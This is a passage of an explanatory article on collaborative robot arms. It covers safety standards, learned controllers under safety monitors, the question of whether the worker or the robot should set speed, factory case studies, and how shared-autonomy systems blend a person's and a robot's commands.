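Hand-guided control removes most of these calculations because the operator supplies the movement. She needs a clear view of the space and a guidance device with its own emergency stop, and the arm is not allowed to move by itself. The integrator still limits the arm's speed and position. EU-OSHA suggests the method for some maintenance work, but it would make little sense for a routine the arm repeats all day, since the operator would have to guide the arm by hand throughout.

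### What changed in the 2025 standard

For nearly a decade, the safety rules for cobots were in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016. When the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) revised its robot safety standard, it incorporated most of that specification into ISO 10218-2. ISO (2016) still lists the specification as published and due for revision.

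According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the separation formula is now in a normative annex, which anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply. The contact limits for 29 body regions are in an informative annex, which formally only gives guidance, although the binding text refers to it. Integrators must also measure forces and pressures where contact is possible. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, and perhaps to discourage factories from using cobots where collaboration isn't strictly necessary.

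Two of the less conspicuous changes to the standard affect who controls the arm. Integrators must now protect safety settings against unauthorised changes, partly with checksums, which reveal whether someone has altered a file. The handbook must also state the arm's stopping distances and how many people the monitoring allows for. The worker therefore cannot easily change the limits, but she, or someone acting for her, has a better chance of finding out what they are.

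### Learned motion under separate limits

Conventional robots replay movements an engineer programmed. Increasingly, engineers train a neural network on demonstrations and let it choose the movements, which makes the arm better at handling parts that vary but harder to predict. A common safeguard is separate software that checks each command and can slow, change or block it.

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, tested two robot arms on a working production line in South Korea. The arms picked up electric motors, pushed flexible cables into holes with less than a millimetre to spare, and soldered them. Learned controllers handled the delicate parts, and conventional programming handled the rest. A safety monitor with a laser sensor slowed the arms to 70% of normal speed when it detected something in an outer zone, and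 stopped them when it detected something in the inner zone. A coloured light on the table showed the workers which mode was active.

The system made 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes, without a fence. Each motor took 159 seconds when nothing interrupted the work, compared with 141 for experienced workers. At that rate, 108 motors would have taken 4 hours and 46 minutes, so slowdowns, pauses and material handling added roughly 24 minutes, or 8%. That is a modest delay in exchange for working without a fence, but a single shift is a short test of safety, and Kim and colleagues all work for the robot's manufacturer. The monitor that limits the robot's learned motion is also a learned neural network, and it has no safety certification.

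Safety layers have had mixed results when tested on more general learned policies. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way was tested with an obstacle added. It completed none of 20 runs without contact when it had no safety layer, and all 20 when it had one. Moving hazards are harder to avoid. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), a safety layer reduced collisions from 66% of episodes to 27%, while the robot completed its task about as often as before (63% and 61%). That collision rate is still too high for factory use.

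A low collision rate can also be misleading. *MANIGUARD* (2026) found that when learned policies attempted tasks without specific training, half to four-fifths of their apparent safety came from attempts where the robot never touched the objects it was meant to handle. Its preferred measure counts an attempt only if the robot finishes the task and breaks no safety rule. After training on safe examples, the policies met that standard in 7.5% to 29.8% of attempts.

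Machine learning can also reduce stops without changing the safety layer. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how much the existing safety rules would slow the arm in a given situation. Software then decided the order of the robot's work, choosing each next task to minimise the delay. If the worker is busy at the left of the bench, for instance, the robot might fetch from the right first. Cycle times fell significantly in a picking and packing task.

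### How the adjustments go wrong

Speed and separation monitoring works only if the sensors detect the person. A part, a shelf or her own body can hide her hand from a camera. Bricher and Müller found that hidden areas and mismatches between the camera's two views produced impossible depth readings, some close to zero. Their software prevents false alarms by discarding readings below a threshold, but it could also discard the reading from a real hand very close to the camera.

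Delay is easier to quantify. In the worked example, each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 21 cm to the required separation. Fast joint control doesn't remove the delay, because interpreting the camera image is often the slowest step. In *CarryOn*, the safety check took 21 milliseconds and perception took 171. A controller with a 2-millisecond cycle would run about 85 cycles on the same image before getting the next one. The longest delays occur when a person moves just after the camera captures an image, because the system must then go through most of its steps twice before responding.

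A separation distance that was right at installation can also become too short. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that heat, wear, a heavier load or a dirty sensor can change how quickly an arm reacts and stops. The paper calculates a required separation of 1.90 m for one set of values, then gives a case in which a robot 2.0 m from a person is about 0.86 m too close for the day's conditions. Somebody has to keep measuring the stopping distance, a form of human control that is easy to neglect because the arm looks the same when its stopping distance changes.

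Predictions fail when people move suddenly. In a live test of Parma and colleagues' bounded controller, the arm sometimes kept moving towards a person who was already inside the minimum distance, because she had approached faster than the controller predicted and the arm could not reverse at once. It then braked and usually backed away. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger allowance, which would make such cases rarer but would also make the arm slow down or stop more often when nobody is in danger.

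Much of the engineering is finding an acceptable balance between these two errors. Needless stops waste time. They also make it hard to predict how long a job will take, as *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) notes, and they may tempt people to bypass the sensors. As a partial solution, *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes tracking where people stand, building a map over time, and redrawing the zones to match. This could spare the worker many needless stops, but it also means recording her movements.

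### What people can still set

People still make the decisions that shape the arm's adjustments. In a typical cell, the division is roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed, distance and force | The integrator, through the risk assessment | Before work starts |
| Protective and warning zones | The integrator, when laying out the cell | Before work starts |
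| Pace of production | A manager | Each shift or order |
| Order of tasks | A programmer or manager, and sometimes software | In advance, or as the work proceeds |
| Restart after a fault | The operator, from outside the shared space | After a check |
| Stop | Anyone in the shared space | At any moment |

The worker can stop the arm and may also decide when it restarts after a fault. After an ordinary slowdown, or a stop to keep its distance from a person, the arm resumes by itself. EU-OSHA recommends involving workers when a factory plans the cell, which would give them some influence over the limits and zones before they are set.

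She also has some unofficial control over the arm, because it slows down when she leans in. A worker with a sore wrist could use this to get a moment's rest, but output would drop, and she might have to explain why. If her manager judges her by the number of parts she finishes, each slowdown counts against her, which puts pressure on her to keep her hands back and fit her movements to the arm's. No safety rule has failed in that case, because the separation formula uses only speeds, times and distances and doesn't specify who should adapt to whom.

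A robot arm can change a person's job considerably while staying within its limits, as the Korean production line shows. Before the robot, one operator ran a dipping machine, soldered the cables and tested the motors in turn. Afterwards, the robot did the soldering, and the operator loaded and removed materials every 12 to 15 minutes and tested motors in between. Kim and colleagues estimate that this stage of production could run 81% to 99% faster. The safety monitor would have worked equally well whether the operator was glad to give up the soldering or missed it as the most skilled part of the job.

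Safety limits leave the worker more choice than this division of decisions suggests. The separation formula gives the arm's maximum speed at a given distance, and any lower speed also satisfies it. An integrator could therefore lock the maximum and give the worker a dial to set the speed below it. The arm would still slow down automatically when her hand came near, and she could choose its speed the rest of the time.

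## Should the worker or the cobot decide when the cobot changes speed?

An arm that slows automatically but also has a speed dial combines two designs that researchers usually treat as rivals. In adaptive automation, the machine changes its own behaviour or level of assistance, while in adaptable automation the person changes it. The safety limits apply either way, so the disagreement is about who should choose among the speeds those limits allow.

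### The case for each design

Adaptive automation doesn't interrupt the worker. If the arm moves too fast while she is pressing a bearing onto a shaft, an adaptive arm may slow down before she reacts. With an adjustable arm, she has to notice the problem, decide what speed she wants and reach for a button. Work can also go more smoothly when the arm matches its timing to hers. Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025), in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, cite a computer-based experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people finished a task faster with a partner that adapted to them than with a fixed procedure. They also preferred the adaptive partner, especially when it anticipated what they would do next.

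Wider research on adaptive automation also supports letting the machine decide, provided the person can override it. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced people's workload and moderately improved performance. People's trust developed better when they could see what the machine was changing and quickly override it. Opaque or badly timed changes could erode trust, narrow people's attention and make it harder for them to keep their skills.

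One argument for adaptable automation, in which the worker sets the speed, is that she knows things sensors can't measure. A camera can locate her hand, but it can't detect that her wrist hurts or that she is teaching a new colleague. Adding sensors for heart rate or brain activity would not solve this problem. As Vogl (2026) points out in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, detecting a change in someone's condition doesn't establish what the change means or whether the machine should intervene. A worker who sets the speed herself also knows when and why it changed, so the arm is easier to predict. Because she has to keep judging whether the speed is right, she is less likely to stop paying attention to the arm.

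Research on job quality also supports giving the worker the choice. In Robert Karasek's demand-control model, strain develops when a job is demanding and the worker has little say over how to meet the demands. Production workers often have little say, so a small choice could matter more to them than to an engineer.

Gloria Calhoun, who studies how people work with automation, has written on both sides of this question. In a 2012 paper on supervisory control, in which a person oversees machines without operating them directly, she and her co-authors wrote that adaptable automation can make people more attentive and confident but adds to their workload. They suggested that an adaptive system might work better overall. By 2022 she was arguing for adaptable automation, in a paper with "Adaptable (Not Adaptive)" in its title. She also warned that people may reject automatic changes, or lose track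 of what the machine is doing, if the changes are hard to predict. By her count, publications on adaptive automation outnumbered those on adaptable automation by ten to one, so engineers had put far less effort into making manual adjustment easy. Berretta and colleagues connect her argument for human authority with concerns about transparency, trust and accountability as machines become more autonomous.

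Giving people a choice doesn't always improve their results. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, studied a decision aid for controlling uninhabited vehicles and let some people choose how much information it gave about its advice. People used the aid more accurately when it gave more information, but choosing the amount themselves made them no more accurate than having it fixed. A worker might still value control over the arm's speed, even if it doesn't help her build more gearboxes.

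### A gearbox, a robot and three speed rules

Few experiments have compared the two designs directly. Berretta and colleagues compared them using a real robot arm and added a third group whose robot never changed speed. Their title, which includes the word "maybe", is a reply to Calhoun's.

Each participant first assembled a simplified gearbox by hand and then assembled four more with the robot. The arm held a gear while the participant inserted a shaft and bearings, and then placed the assembled parts in the housing. At the end it inserted eight screws, which the participant fastened from below. The robot's top speed was 500 millimetres per second, and the groups differed in how it used that range:

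- In the static group, the arm always moved at 65% of its top speed, or 325 mm/s.
- In the adaptable group, participants had three buttons on the robot's control panel, for 150, 325 and 500 mm/s. The arm started at the middle speed.
- In the adaptive group, a camera tracked the participant's head and hands. Every 200 milliseconds, the controller calculated the shortest distance between them and the arm's tool, and set the speed accordingly.

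The adaptive arm stopped when that distance was 0.25 m or less and ran at top speed when it was 0.75 m or more. In between, its speed rose in a straight line:

v = 500 × (d − 0.25) / 0.5

Here d is the distance in metres and v the speed in mm/s. At 0.5 m, halfway between the two thresholds, the arm moved at 250 mm/s. It matched the static arm's 325 mm/s at 0.575 m, and was slower than the static arm when the participant was closer and faster when she was further away. This rule is cruder than the separation formula because it ignores how fast the person is moving. The camera could misplace a hand by up to 0.2 m, so the engineers added a safety buffer that made the arm even slower at close range.

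Berretta and colleagues recruited 31 people and analysed the results of 27, with 10 in the static group, 6 in the adaptive group and 11 in the adaptable group. The table gives the average for each group. "Flow" means being absorbed in an activity and feeling in control of it, and "workplace fit" is a person's feeling that the work process suits them.

| Measure | Static | Adaptive | Adaptable | Statistically significant differences |
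|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (1 to 11) | 4.68 | 8.46 | 6.91 | Adaptive higher than static |
| Autonomy in decisions (1 to 5) | 1.17 | 2.22 | 2.45 | Adaptable higher than static |
| Workplace fit (1 to 6) | 1.67 | 3.33 | 2.62 | Adaptive higher than static |
| Task demands (1 to 7) | 1.70 | 1.83 | 2.52 | Adaptable higher than static |
| Cycle time (seconds) | 446 | 320 | 381 | All three pairs |

Both ways of varying the speed did better than a fixed speed, but the adaptive and adaptable groups did not differ significantly from each other on any of the four ratings. The adaptive robot may produce more flow than speed buttons do, and buttons may give people more autonomy, but these results don't establish either.

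The autonomy ratings are the most surprising, since only one group had buttons. Berretta and colleagues suggest that participants with the adaptive robot controlled it indirectly, because they could slow it by leaning in once they understood that it responded to distance. Even so, both groups rated their autonomy below the middle of the scale. Choosing the speed gives workers little autonomy when someone else has fixed the task, the order of the steps and the tools.

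The higher demands in the adaptable group may have been a slight improvement. The scale ran from "too low" through "exactly right" to "too high", and every group's average was near the "too low" end. The participants found the work too easy, and the buttons gave them a little more to think about. By the fourth gearbox, the difference had shrunk.

The groups did not differ significantly in perceived safety, the robot's perceived intelligence or satisfaction with the collaboration. Trust in the robot rose with use. Before working with it, participants in the static group rated their trust at 3.2 out of 5 and those in the adaptive group at 4.43, although the overall difference between groups was just short of significant. After four gearboxes, all three groups rated their trust between 4.35 and 4.57. What participants had heard about the robot's abilities may have affected their trust at first,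 but less so once they had seen it work.

### Why the cycle times are hard to interpret

On average, the adaptive group's cycles were 28% shorter than the static group's, partly because the static arm could not exceed 325 mm/s, while the other two could reach 500 mm/s. Berretta and colleagues call the comparison somewhat unfair for this reason. The gap would probably have been smaller if they had set the static arm to a higher speed.

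The 16% gap between the adaptive and adaptable groups is harder to explain. The adaptive arm could never move faster than the adaptable arm's highest setting, and most people in the adaptable group soon used their buttons to choose that setting, so the arm's top speed can't explain the difference. The measured time ran from the arm's first movement to its last, so it probably also included participants' own steps in between. Either the adaptive arm helped people work more fluently, or the six people in that group happened to be quick.

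Participants in the adaptable group changed the speed 1.07 times on average, and one never touched the buttons. They mostly picked a speed and kept it, which weakens the argument that adjustable robots interrupt people, at least if the interruption is pressing a button. Berretta and colleagues suggest that merely having to consider whether the speed is right disturbs concentration. But participants may also have had little reason to adjust the speed. Even at the top setting they sometimes had to wait for the robot, so the change many of them probably wanted, a faster arm, wasn't available. A stronger test of adaptable automation would offer choices that people want to revisit as they work.

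The small groups limit all of these results. With six people in the adaptive group, one or two unusual participants could noticeably shift an average, and real differences could easily go undetected. After the experiment, participants had to say whether the robot's speed had been fixed, automatic or adjustable, and Berretta and colleagues excluded the four who answered incorrectly. That makes sense for studying how people respond to a rule they have noticed, but some factory workers wouldn't notice the rule, and they might benefit less. The participants were also unusually well educated, with more than half holding a master's degree or a doctorate.

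Berretta and colleagues call the study exploratory and use it to propose hypotheses for larger studies. They tentatively favour adaptive control for simple, highly structured work, and expect a worker's own control to matter more when the task is demanding or risky. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment included only simple work.

### Other gains from adaptation, and what they cost

In an earlier experiment, published in 2015, Lasota and Shah varied the arm's path instead of its speed. One robot adapted its movements to stay out of the person's way, while the other kept to its usual movements. People trusted the adaptive robot more, but Berretta and colleagues point out that the fixed robot's path conflicted with the person's, which led to waiting. The experiment is good evidence that a robot should avoid getting in someone's way. It doesn't show who should decide how the robot does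 this, because nobody in the experiment could choose to change its path.

People can also find a robot's initiative unsettling. Munzer and colleagues compared a robot that followed a person's instructions with one that learned from earlier rounds which action the person expected, and then acted partly by itself. People found the second robot more helpful but also feared it more. This doesn't conflict with Lasota and Shah's result, which concerned trust and used a robot that got in the way as the comparison. People may welcome a robot that yields to them but feel less comfortable with one that takes the next step unasked.

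### Forty students and a cobot they could redesign

In *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies*, Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen (2025) studied what workers would do if they could change more than the cobot's speed. They gave 40 Dutch students different amounts of discretion over how to meet the demands of a job, which work psychologists call job decision latitude. Each student assembled five customised computer keyboards by hand and then the same five with a cobot. Each keyboard had 40 prescribed keys, and the students had seven and a half minutes to hand it in without errors. The cobot could fetch the empty keyboard, scan its barcode, collect the keys and check the finished product.

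One group of students could only pause the cobot. A second could also change its speed and take tasks back from it. The third could do all of this and edit the cobot's program. The researchers planted a fault that made the cobot deliver some wrong keys, to test whether the students were paying attention. The students were supposed to leave those keys alone.

| What students could change | Students | Keyboards finished faster than by hand | Students who handled most of the planted faults correctly |
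|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only | 15 | 16 of 75 (21%) | 6 of 15 |
| Pause, speed and division of tasks | 13 | 28 of 64 (44%) | 4 of 11 |
| All of these and the program | 12 | 21 of 59 (36%) | 8 of 11 |

Being able to pause the cobot did almost nothing to help the students shape their work. Only three of the 15 in the first group paused it, and ten said afterwards that having only that option was too limiting. All their ratings of autonomy were lower than when they worked by hand. Most followed the cobot's moderate pace, let their attention wander and accepted wrong keys.

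Twelve of the 13 students in the second group sped the cobot up, and ten took over at least one of its tasks, usually because they thought they could fetch or scan a keyboard faster themselves. Five students who had been slow by hand made most of the gains in speed. But the students then struggled to keep up with the pace they had chosen, and only four of the 11 whose checks could be assessed dealt correctly with most of the faults. The share of keyboards handed in on time and without errors did not improve.

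In the third group, half of the students edited the program. Some removed needless stops, and some found and deleted the planted fault, which partly explains the group's good score on the faults. Two who edited the program without help ended up with a cobot that missed keys or halted in unexpected places. Nine of the 12 students asked for help, 22 times in all, and the number of keyboards that met both the deadline and the quality standard fell by 9%. Some students reported much more autonomy than others, and many reported less than when they had worked by hand.

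That last finding qualifies the result from the gearbox experiment, in which speed buttons raised autonomy compared with a robot that never changed speed. The keyboard experiment compared the cobot with manual work, and even a cobot with many options often reduced autonomy. Most students in the second group felt that they made more decisions but had less say over their schedule and methods, since they often had to wait for the cobot. A company that replaces manual work with an adjustable cobot could therefore be right that the cobot gives workers more autonomy than a fixed one would, even if the workers correctly feel that they have lost some.

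Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen describe these patterns without testing whether they are statistically significant, and most of the students were studying technical subjects. Everyone worked by hand first, so practice should have made the second round faster, yet only about a third of the keyboards took less time with the cobot. Offering so much choice also required workstations that took six months to build and an assistant who had to be present to answer questions.

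### What happens in factories

Results from outside the laboratory are also mixed. Nikolova and colleagues found a contrast between repetitive and more varied jobs, which suggests that a robot's effect on autonomy depends on the job. Kaur and colleagues reported a link between autonomy and help given only when needed. This fits either design, since the cobot could detect that a worker needs help or the worker could ask for it.

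Factory operators often report gaining autonomy when they work with cobots. Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 managers and operators at 15 small and medium-sized Dutch manufacturers for *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces*. Seventeen operators sorted cards to show which features of their work had increased, decreased or stayed the same since the cobot arrived. None reported less autonomy. Nine reported more freedom to choose their methods, eight said they made more decisions, and seven reported more control over their schedule. On each measure, the others noticed no change.

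Operators seldom got this freedom from controlling the cobot's movements while they worked beside it, because most of these cobots welded, loaded machines or packed boxes by themselves, for between five minutes and ten hours. Operators could decide whether to do a job by hand or give it to the cobot, and could do something else while it ran. Most also programmed it. At one firm, staff ran the cobot slowly to keep the process stable, so workers' comfort isn't the only reason to choose a lower speed.

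The same freedom made operators less attentive. At nine of the 15 firms, they came to monitor the cobot or its output less closely. At five, the cobot repeatedly stood idle because nobody had noticed that it had stopped. Wolffgramm and colleagues had to rely on people's memories of how work had been before the cobot. They included only firms whose cobots had been in production for at least six months, so firms that had tried a cobot and given up would not appear in the results.

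Management's influence is easiest to see when the cobot breaks down. Fourteen of the 17 operators said their jobs now involved more problem-solving, because cobots caused more technical trouble than manual work did. For some of the others, nothing had changed because their employers didn't authorise them to fix the cobot, so a fault could leave them waiting for a technician.

### Is it the robot or the management?

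Three case studies from Michigan's car industry suggest how much the organisation of work can matter. For *Boundary Crossings*, Pietrykowski and Folster (2019) interviewed owners, managers, engineers and production workers at three companies, which they gave invented names.

The first, a large carmaker with a unionised workforce, used cobots to inspect engines for oil leaks and loose connections. People had previously done this by eye, and skilled workers became responsible for controlling and maintaining the cobots. The company introduced them cautiously because another large manufacturer had failed to get robots onto its factory floor, where workers did not trust its plans for them. The carmaker later announced a centre to train workers in the technology.

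The second company made engine and transmission parts and had fewer than 100 employees. It avoided outside integrators because they would have kept control of the programming. Its lead engineer learned to do the work himself, then trained the production and maintenance teams, which took charge of the process and of future installations. Over four years the company installed 12 cobots. Output on its large projects rose from about 1,600 to 3,400 parts a day, partly because the machines could run through a third shift without people.

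Staff at the third company, which made vehicle badges, had been working unwanted weekend overtime because the company couldn't hire enough people. They welcomed the cobots and named some of them after characters from *Peanuts*. Supervisors could change programs and clear most errors, three technicians were available on every shift, and the company paid people more as they gained skills. Even there, a team leader who liked the cobots said one worked so fast that she had to watch it.

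Pietrykowski and Folster conclude that automation has no single effect on what workers can do and decide. They attribute the differences partly to whether workers had a union and how each company organised production. This is plausible, especially for programming. When an outside firm writes the code, workers have to ask for every change, whereas trained workers can make some changes themselves. But comparing three companies can't isolate the cause, because they also differed in size, products and the tasks they gave the cobots. The interviews contain few complaints, but workers may have been reluctant to criticise their cobots to Folster, who worked for a cobot distributor.

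The cobot's design has effects of its own. In the gearbox experiment, everyone did the same task for the same researchers, yet changing the speed rule changed how the work felt. Design also determines what management can offer, since managers can't let workers choose a speed if the arm has only one. But management decides who may use an option, who gets training, and what happens to someone who uses it to work more slowly.

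The keyboard experiment shows why that last decision matters. The students in the third group could edit the cobot's program, but half said they left it alone because of the deadline. Most students who could change the speed made the cobot faster, and only two slowed it down. Without the deadline, they might have chosen differently. But every group had the same deadline, so the experiment can't show how much of this behaviour the deadline caused. A clearer test would give teams identical cobots and speed dials, and vary only the production target and whether working slowly affected anyone's pay.

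Until someone runs that test, the best-supported arrangement for a bench like the one in the earlier example is automatic slowing plus a speed dial for the worker. She would probably adjust the dial rarely, as the gearbox participants did, so it would take little of her attention. The dial would give her a real choice only if her manager accepted the lower output when she turned the speed down.

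## How can a person and a robot steer the same movement?

In shared autonomy, a person's command and a machine's command together determine one action. If a worker pushes a joystick forwards while the controller calculates that the gripper should go right, the arm moves diagonally. A speed dial would let the worker choose how fast the arm moves, but the controller would still set the path.

Much of the research concerns assistive arms, which people with limited use of their own arms steer with a joystick. Steering one without the robot's help, called teleoperation, is hard because the gripper can move and turn in more ways than the joystick can. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), 18 people steered an arm with a game controller and had to switch between one mode for moving the gripper horizontally and another for moving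 it up and down. A worker using a joystick to guide a heavy part into a housing would have the same problem.

Shared autonomy usually takes three steps, which the controller repeats throughout the movement:

1. It infers the goal. Software lists the possible goals, such as the objects on a table, and estimates which one the person wants from her commands and the gripper's position.
2. It computes a helpful command, often just a straight line from the gripper to the likeliest goal.
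3. It combines this command with the person's, which engineers call arbitration.

### Blending two commands

The usual way to combine the commands is a weighted average:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × human command

The arbitration weight α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the robot has full control). Some papers use α for the human's share instead, so their values are converted below.

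Suppose the person pushes straight ahead and the robot's equally strong command points directly right. The arm then turns away from her command by an angle whose tangent is α / (1 − α).

| α | Turn away from the person's command | Speed, compared with either command alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.25 | 18° | 79% |
| 0.5 | 45° | 71% |
| 0.75 | 72° | 79% |
| 1 | 90° | 100% |

The arm also slows down, because the two commands partly cancel out. Some designers avoid this by blending only the direction. In the system described in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), the joystick sets the speed, except close to the goal, and the arm moves only while the person is pushing the joystick. Even when α is 1, she can start, stop and pace the movement, although she can't steer it.

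α affects the direction of movement only when the two commands point in different directions. An average can then be worse than either command. If the person steers left around an obstacle while the robot steers right, an equal blend can send the arm straight into it.

*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes a system that gives the person more control at "decision points", where the robot has several reasonable options, such as two ways around an obstacle or two objects to grasp. Once only one option remains likely, the robot contributes more. This worked better than direct control in the paper's experiments, but the users were simulated. A real person might hesitate or change her mind when the system leaves the choice to her.

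### Ways to set the robot's share

Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa described shared control as this kind of blending in a 2013 paper that later researchers have built on. The robot's share rises with its confidence in the inferred goal. Engineers can measure that confidence by the gripper's distance from the goal or by the goal's estimated probability. They must also decide how quickly the share should rise. A timid system helps only when it is very confident, while an aggressive one takes over sooner. In Dragan and Srinivasa's user study, people's preferences seemed to depend on how accurate the predictions were and how hard the task felt.

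Belsare and colleagues calculated confidence in each possible goal as follows:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

When the person pushes the joystick all the way, agreement is 1 if she steers straight towards the object, 0 if she steers at right angles to it, and −1 if she steers directly away. Very close to the object, the distance term is almost 0.7, so confidence is nearly 1 if she steers towards the object and still about 0.4 if she steers away from it. Belsare and colleagues chose these weights after a small pilot study, but the formula has an obvious weakness when someone reaches past one object to get another.

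Using a goal's probability causes a different problem, which Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*. Suppose the software lists a cup and a bottle as possible goals, but the person wants a spoon. Her movements so far would have a probability of one in a thousand if she wanted the cup and one in a hundred thousand if she wanted the bottle, so neither goal explains them well. But the software assumes that one of the two goals must be right, so it gives the cup a probability of 99%. When Zurek and colleagues tested an unlisted goal, the probability of a wrong goal quickly approached 1, which would have given the robot full control.

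They instead measured how well the likeliest goal explains the person's movements. Their software compares the cost of the best path to that goal with the cost of the path she has taken so far, plus the best way to finish it. The difference is the extra cost, and apart from a small correction the confidence score is:

β = (time steps × command dimensions) / (2 × extra cost)

A direct route to a known goal is close to optimal, so β is high. The robot's share of control is 0 when β is 1 or less, and 1 − 1/β when it is higher, so a β of 2 gives the robot half the control and a β of 4 gives it three quarters. If the movement fits no known goal, the person steers alone. But someone with very unsteady control may seem to be heading for an unknown goal when she wants a known one, and so lose the robot's help when she needs it most.

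Designers can also cap the robot's share. Belsare and colleagues set the limit at 0.8 so that the person always had some influence. At that limit, if the two commands are equally strong, a robot command at right angles to the person's turns the arm 76 degrees away from the direction she commands, and a directly opposed one moves the arm the robot's way at 60% of full speed. She can override an equally strong opposing command only if the robot's share falls when she resists.

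In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015), two people with paralysis in all four limbs controlled a robotic arm through electrodes implanted in their brains. The system capped the robot's share of control by giving each user a minimum share, set according to that person's needs and abilities. The user's share rose when their command differed greatly from the robot's. Because the brain signals were noisy, such a difference might have been a decoding error rather than a sign of what the person wanted. With assistance, the users performed much better and completed tasks they could not manage before. Keeping the robot's share small could therefore give such users less control over what happens, because fewer of their attempts to pick something up would succeed.

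A system can also let people set α themselves, and Collier and colleagues gave their participants a dial for this. In an earlier experiment by Gopinath, Jain and Argall, however, users who could customise the assistance chose settings with worse measured performance than the optimum, even after trying it.

### Letting the person take control by pushing harder

A newer rule lets people change α through the way they steer. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, designed it for people who correct a robot so that engineers can use the corrections to train it. While the person intervenes, the robot's share depends on how closely the two commands agree, how uncertain the robot's software is, and how hard the person pushes:

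α = f(agreement) × f(confidence)

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − push − 0.5)))

Agreement again runs from −1 to 1, confidence is 1 minus the software's uncertainty, and push runs from 0 to 1. If confidence is 0.9 and the person pushes lightly, at 0.2, in the same direction as the robot, the robot's share is 0.84. If she pushes just as lightly but at right angles to the robot's command, its share falls below 0.001. A full push also brings the robot's share close to zero, even if she and the robot agree. The controller smooths these changes by moving α halfway towards its new value at each time step.

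The rule applies separately to horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so a person can raise the gripper without also taking over its horizontal movement.

Smith and colleagues measured how long the arm took to match a person's command to within 20% in direction and speed after she began to intervene. In a simulated coffee-making task, the median was 0.20 seconds with their rule and 1.15 seconds with α fixed at 0.5. Handing over control completely was only slightly faster, at 0.15 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 10 cm in 0.20 seconds and 58 cm in 1.15 seconds, so the choice of rule could determine whether a correction comes in time.

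In a study with 14 beginners and two real tasks, people also finished faster and spent less time intervening with blending than with a complete handover. Smith and colleagues found no difference in how people experienced the two methods. On one scale, perceived smoothness, the results pointed to there being no difference, even though the arm's transitions were measurably smoother with blending.

### When the robot helps with the wrong goal

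Belsare and colleagues tested what happens when the software has the wrong list of goals. They placed a target behind and between two other objects and asked people to reach in and grasp it. People did this with the joystick alone and with two forms of assistance. In one form, the software had only the two front objects on its list. In the other, a camera on the gripper found all three objects.

Near the target, the gripper was also close to the two listed objects, so the software kept assigning high confidence to one or the other. The arm pulled towards each in turn while the person pushed towards the target between them. One participant thought the task was impossible and said that the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". People did worse than with no assistance, even though they had practised correcting a robot with faulty information. According to Belsare and colleagues, participants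 could succeed only because the robot's share never exceeded 0.8.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Joystick alone | Assistance without the target on its list | Assistance with a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4.61 | 2.06 | 5.17 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.33 | 2.06 | 5.06 |
| Frustration | 1.61 | 5.28 | 2.11 |
| Feeling in control | 5.78 | 4.06 | 4.67 |

No participant preferred the assistance when its list of goals lacked the target. That task was designed to be easy to do by hand and hard for that system, so it shows how such a failure develops but not how often one would occur in everyday use. Three of the 18 participants preferred the joystick alone in all three tasks, including one where the assistance had a complete list of goals.

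Zurek and colleagues saw a similar struggle in a simulation with 11 users. Some tasks involved a goal or an action that the software didn't know, such as pouring from a cup. With conventional blending, where the robot's share of control rose as the gripper neared the likeliest known goal, the arm pulled people towards the wrong place. On the pouring task, the movement seemed more efficient by one measure because the path was smooth, but the assistance stopped people from pouring. The new confidence score reduced error and effort on the unfamiliar tasks by withdrawing the assistance, so people did about as well as they did unaided.

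A worker could face the same trouble if she steered a faulty part past its usual housing towards a repair tray. An arm with only the housing on its list would pull the part back. It might detect every object correctly and still fail to track her reason for passing the housing. Adding the tray to the list would solve this case, but she would still need a way to overrule the arm when she had a reason nobody had foreseen.

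### More help, less felt control

Even correct help can weaken the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues asked 24 people to steer a seven-jointed arm towards a small can of tomato paste. The software always had the right goal, which ruled out the kind of misreading that caused the struggles above. Each person tried five levels of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) without being told which was in use. After each one, they rated four statements on a five-point scale, including that the arm had moved as if obeying their will and that they had caused the movement they saw.

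Ratings on all four statements fell as α rose, mostly in the middle of the range. The differences between 0 and 0.25, and between 0.75 and 1, were not statistically significant. Geometry may partly explain this. In the example with perpendicular commands, raising α from 0 to 0.25 turns the arm by 18 degrees, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 turns it by another 27.

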